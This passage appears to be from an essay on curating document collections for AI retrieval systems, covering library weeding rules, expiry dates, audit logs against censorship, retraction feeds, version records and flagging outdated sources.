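Libraries have long had rules for removing old books. Texas publishes a widely used guide called CREW (continuous review, evaluation and weeding). For each subject, it suggests an age and a period without loans after which a librarian should consider discarding a book. For most medical books, the limits are five years since publication and three years since the last loan. The librarian also checks whether the book is misleading, worn out, superseded, trivial, irrelevant to the community or easy to get elsewhere.

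A curator could copy the use of different age limits for different subjects but should be wary of the rule about loans. A passage retrieved only once in two years may be the only one that covers a rare disease, and storing it costs almost nothing. Age is also an imperfect guide, since a five-year limit would have removed the 1990 paper that introduced the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which became more useful in October 2026 than it had been for decades.

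An expiry date makes the check automatic. The curator sets a review date when admitting each document: 31 December for a page of tax rates, two years for a clinical guideline, none for the manual of a pump that is no longer made. If nobody renews the document by then, the software stops retrieving it or adds a notice to any answer that uses it. The software should stop retrieving expired documents where an error could hurt someone, because warnings about sources have little effect on models' answers.

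Reviewing documents before they expire takes regular staff time. If each document expired after two years, the health service with 1,400 documents would have to review 700 a year, or about three every working day. If the staff fell behind, sound documents would disappear from the answers along with stale ones.

### How weeding can hide censorship

An official who wants a document gone can use routine removal as an excuse. Llano County, for example, called its disputed removal of 17 books "weeding". Removals from an AI system are even harder to notice because they don't leave a gap on a shelf.

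Before removing a document, the curator should record the reason. The record should name the rule, the person who applied it, anyone who asked for the removal, and the document that replaces the old one. The curator should also move the old document to an archive that outsiders can read.

Suppose a transport ministry's corpus has 300 reports older than its five-year limit, and 30 of them criticise the ministry. The curator removes 12 of the 300, logging age as the reason each time, and nine of the 12 are critical. A random choice of 12 would have included about one critical report. The log doesn't prove the curator's motive, but because the age limit is stated, a critic can point to the other 288 reports that exceed it and ask why they are still there.

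### Living reviews and retraction feeds

Researchers keep a living systematic review current by repeating the search for new trials on a schedule, often monthly. They add what they find, recalculate the result and publish a new version with the date of the last search. This addresses the problem of documents that are sound but omit later research.

Testing for an effect each time new data arrive raises the chance of finding one that doesn't exist. At the usual 5 percent level, that chance is about 14 percent after five evenly spaced tests. Careful teams adjust for this. The curator also has to decide whether approving version 3 of a source covers version 9. One reasonable rule would be to accept new versions automatically unless the main conclusion changes, in which case a person reads the new version.

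Every night, software can check the corpus against a public list of retractions, withdraw any match at once and tell the curator. The study of retracted papers in training data found that OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers that the researchers looked up. This check takes little work and catches most retractions, but a paper may be wrong for years before a journal retracts it, and nobody will retract the papers that relied on ETH.

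### Version records

A version record gives each document the dates between which it applies, the document it replaces and the one that replaces it. The software can then search in four steps:

1. Work out which date the question concerns, and ask the user if it is unclear.
2. Exclude every version that did not apply on that date.
3. Rank the remaining passages by similarity.
4. Show the version and its dates with the answer.

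The same dates can apply to a publisher, as when Wikipedia rates CNET separately for three periods. Sulpovar and colleagues tested selecting documents by approved version on 30 questions for which the collection also held an outdated document. This method produced acceptable answers 97 percent of the time, compared with 90 to 93 percent for ordinary keyword search, and used about a third as much text. The test was small, and the lead author works for a company that develops such tools.

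It also helps to record what each document depends on. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes a system that records which rules each piece of automated work relied on. When a rule changed, the system repeated only 3 tasks, compared with 18 when starting again. The examples were artificial, but a corpus could use the same idea. If each paper's entry had listed its assumptions, then on 26 October the curator could have found every paper that relied on ETH and sorted the false claims from the unsupported ones.

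### A marked fast lane for new work

A curator can make new work available sooner by keeping a second, smaller collection for work that hasn't passed full vetting. This collection needs its own admission rule, such as a computer-checked proof or the support of two named experts who had no part in the work. The curator removes each document after six months unless the panel has moved it to the main collection.

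The labels should describe what people have checked. For example, Hexagon, a website for mathematical papers, marks the text of Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) as mainly AI-generated, says that humans understand "some parts", and shows the version and date. An assistant's software should display such a label beside the answer.

A fast lane for new sources will let in some mistakes. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar circulated a claimed proof that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, a famous open question in computer science. Other researchers found serious flaws within days, so a curator who had admitted it on the first day would soon have had to remove it. That risk seems acceptable for an assistant that serves researchers, who can read the label and wait. For an assistant that advises patients on medicines, the fast lane should probably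 admit only warnings, such as a new report of a dangerous side effect, because wrongly delaying a treatment for a week usually does less harm than wrongly recommending one.

### When to say that the corpus is too old

If outdated passages are worse than none, as *HoH* found, an assistant should sometimes decline to answer even when it has found a relevant passage. The curator can set a maximum age for passages on each subject. For example, when every retrieved passage on interest rates is more than three months old, the assistant gives the date of the newest one and says that it can't confirm the current rate. For a history question, the passages could be thirty years old and need no warning.

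An age limit lowers coverage and catches only documents with old dates. The reference book by Demaine, Gasarch and Hajiaghayi would have passed any age limit on the day its chapter on ETH became obsolete.
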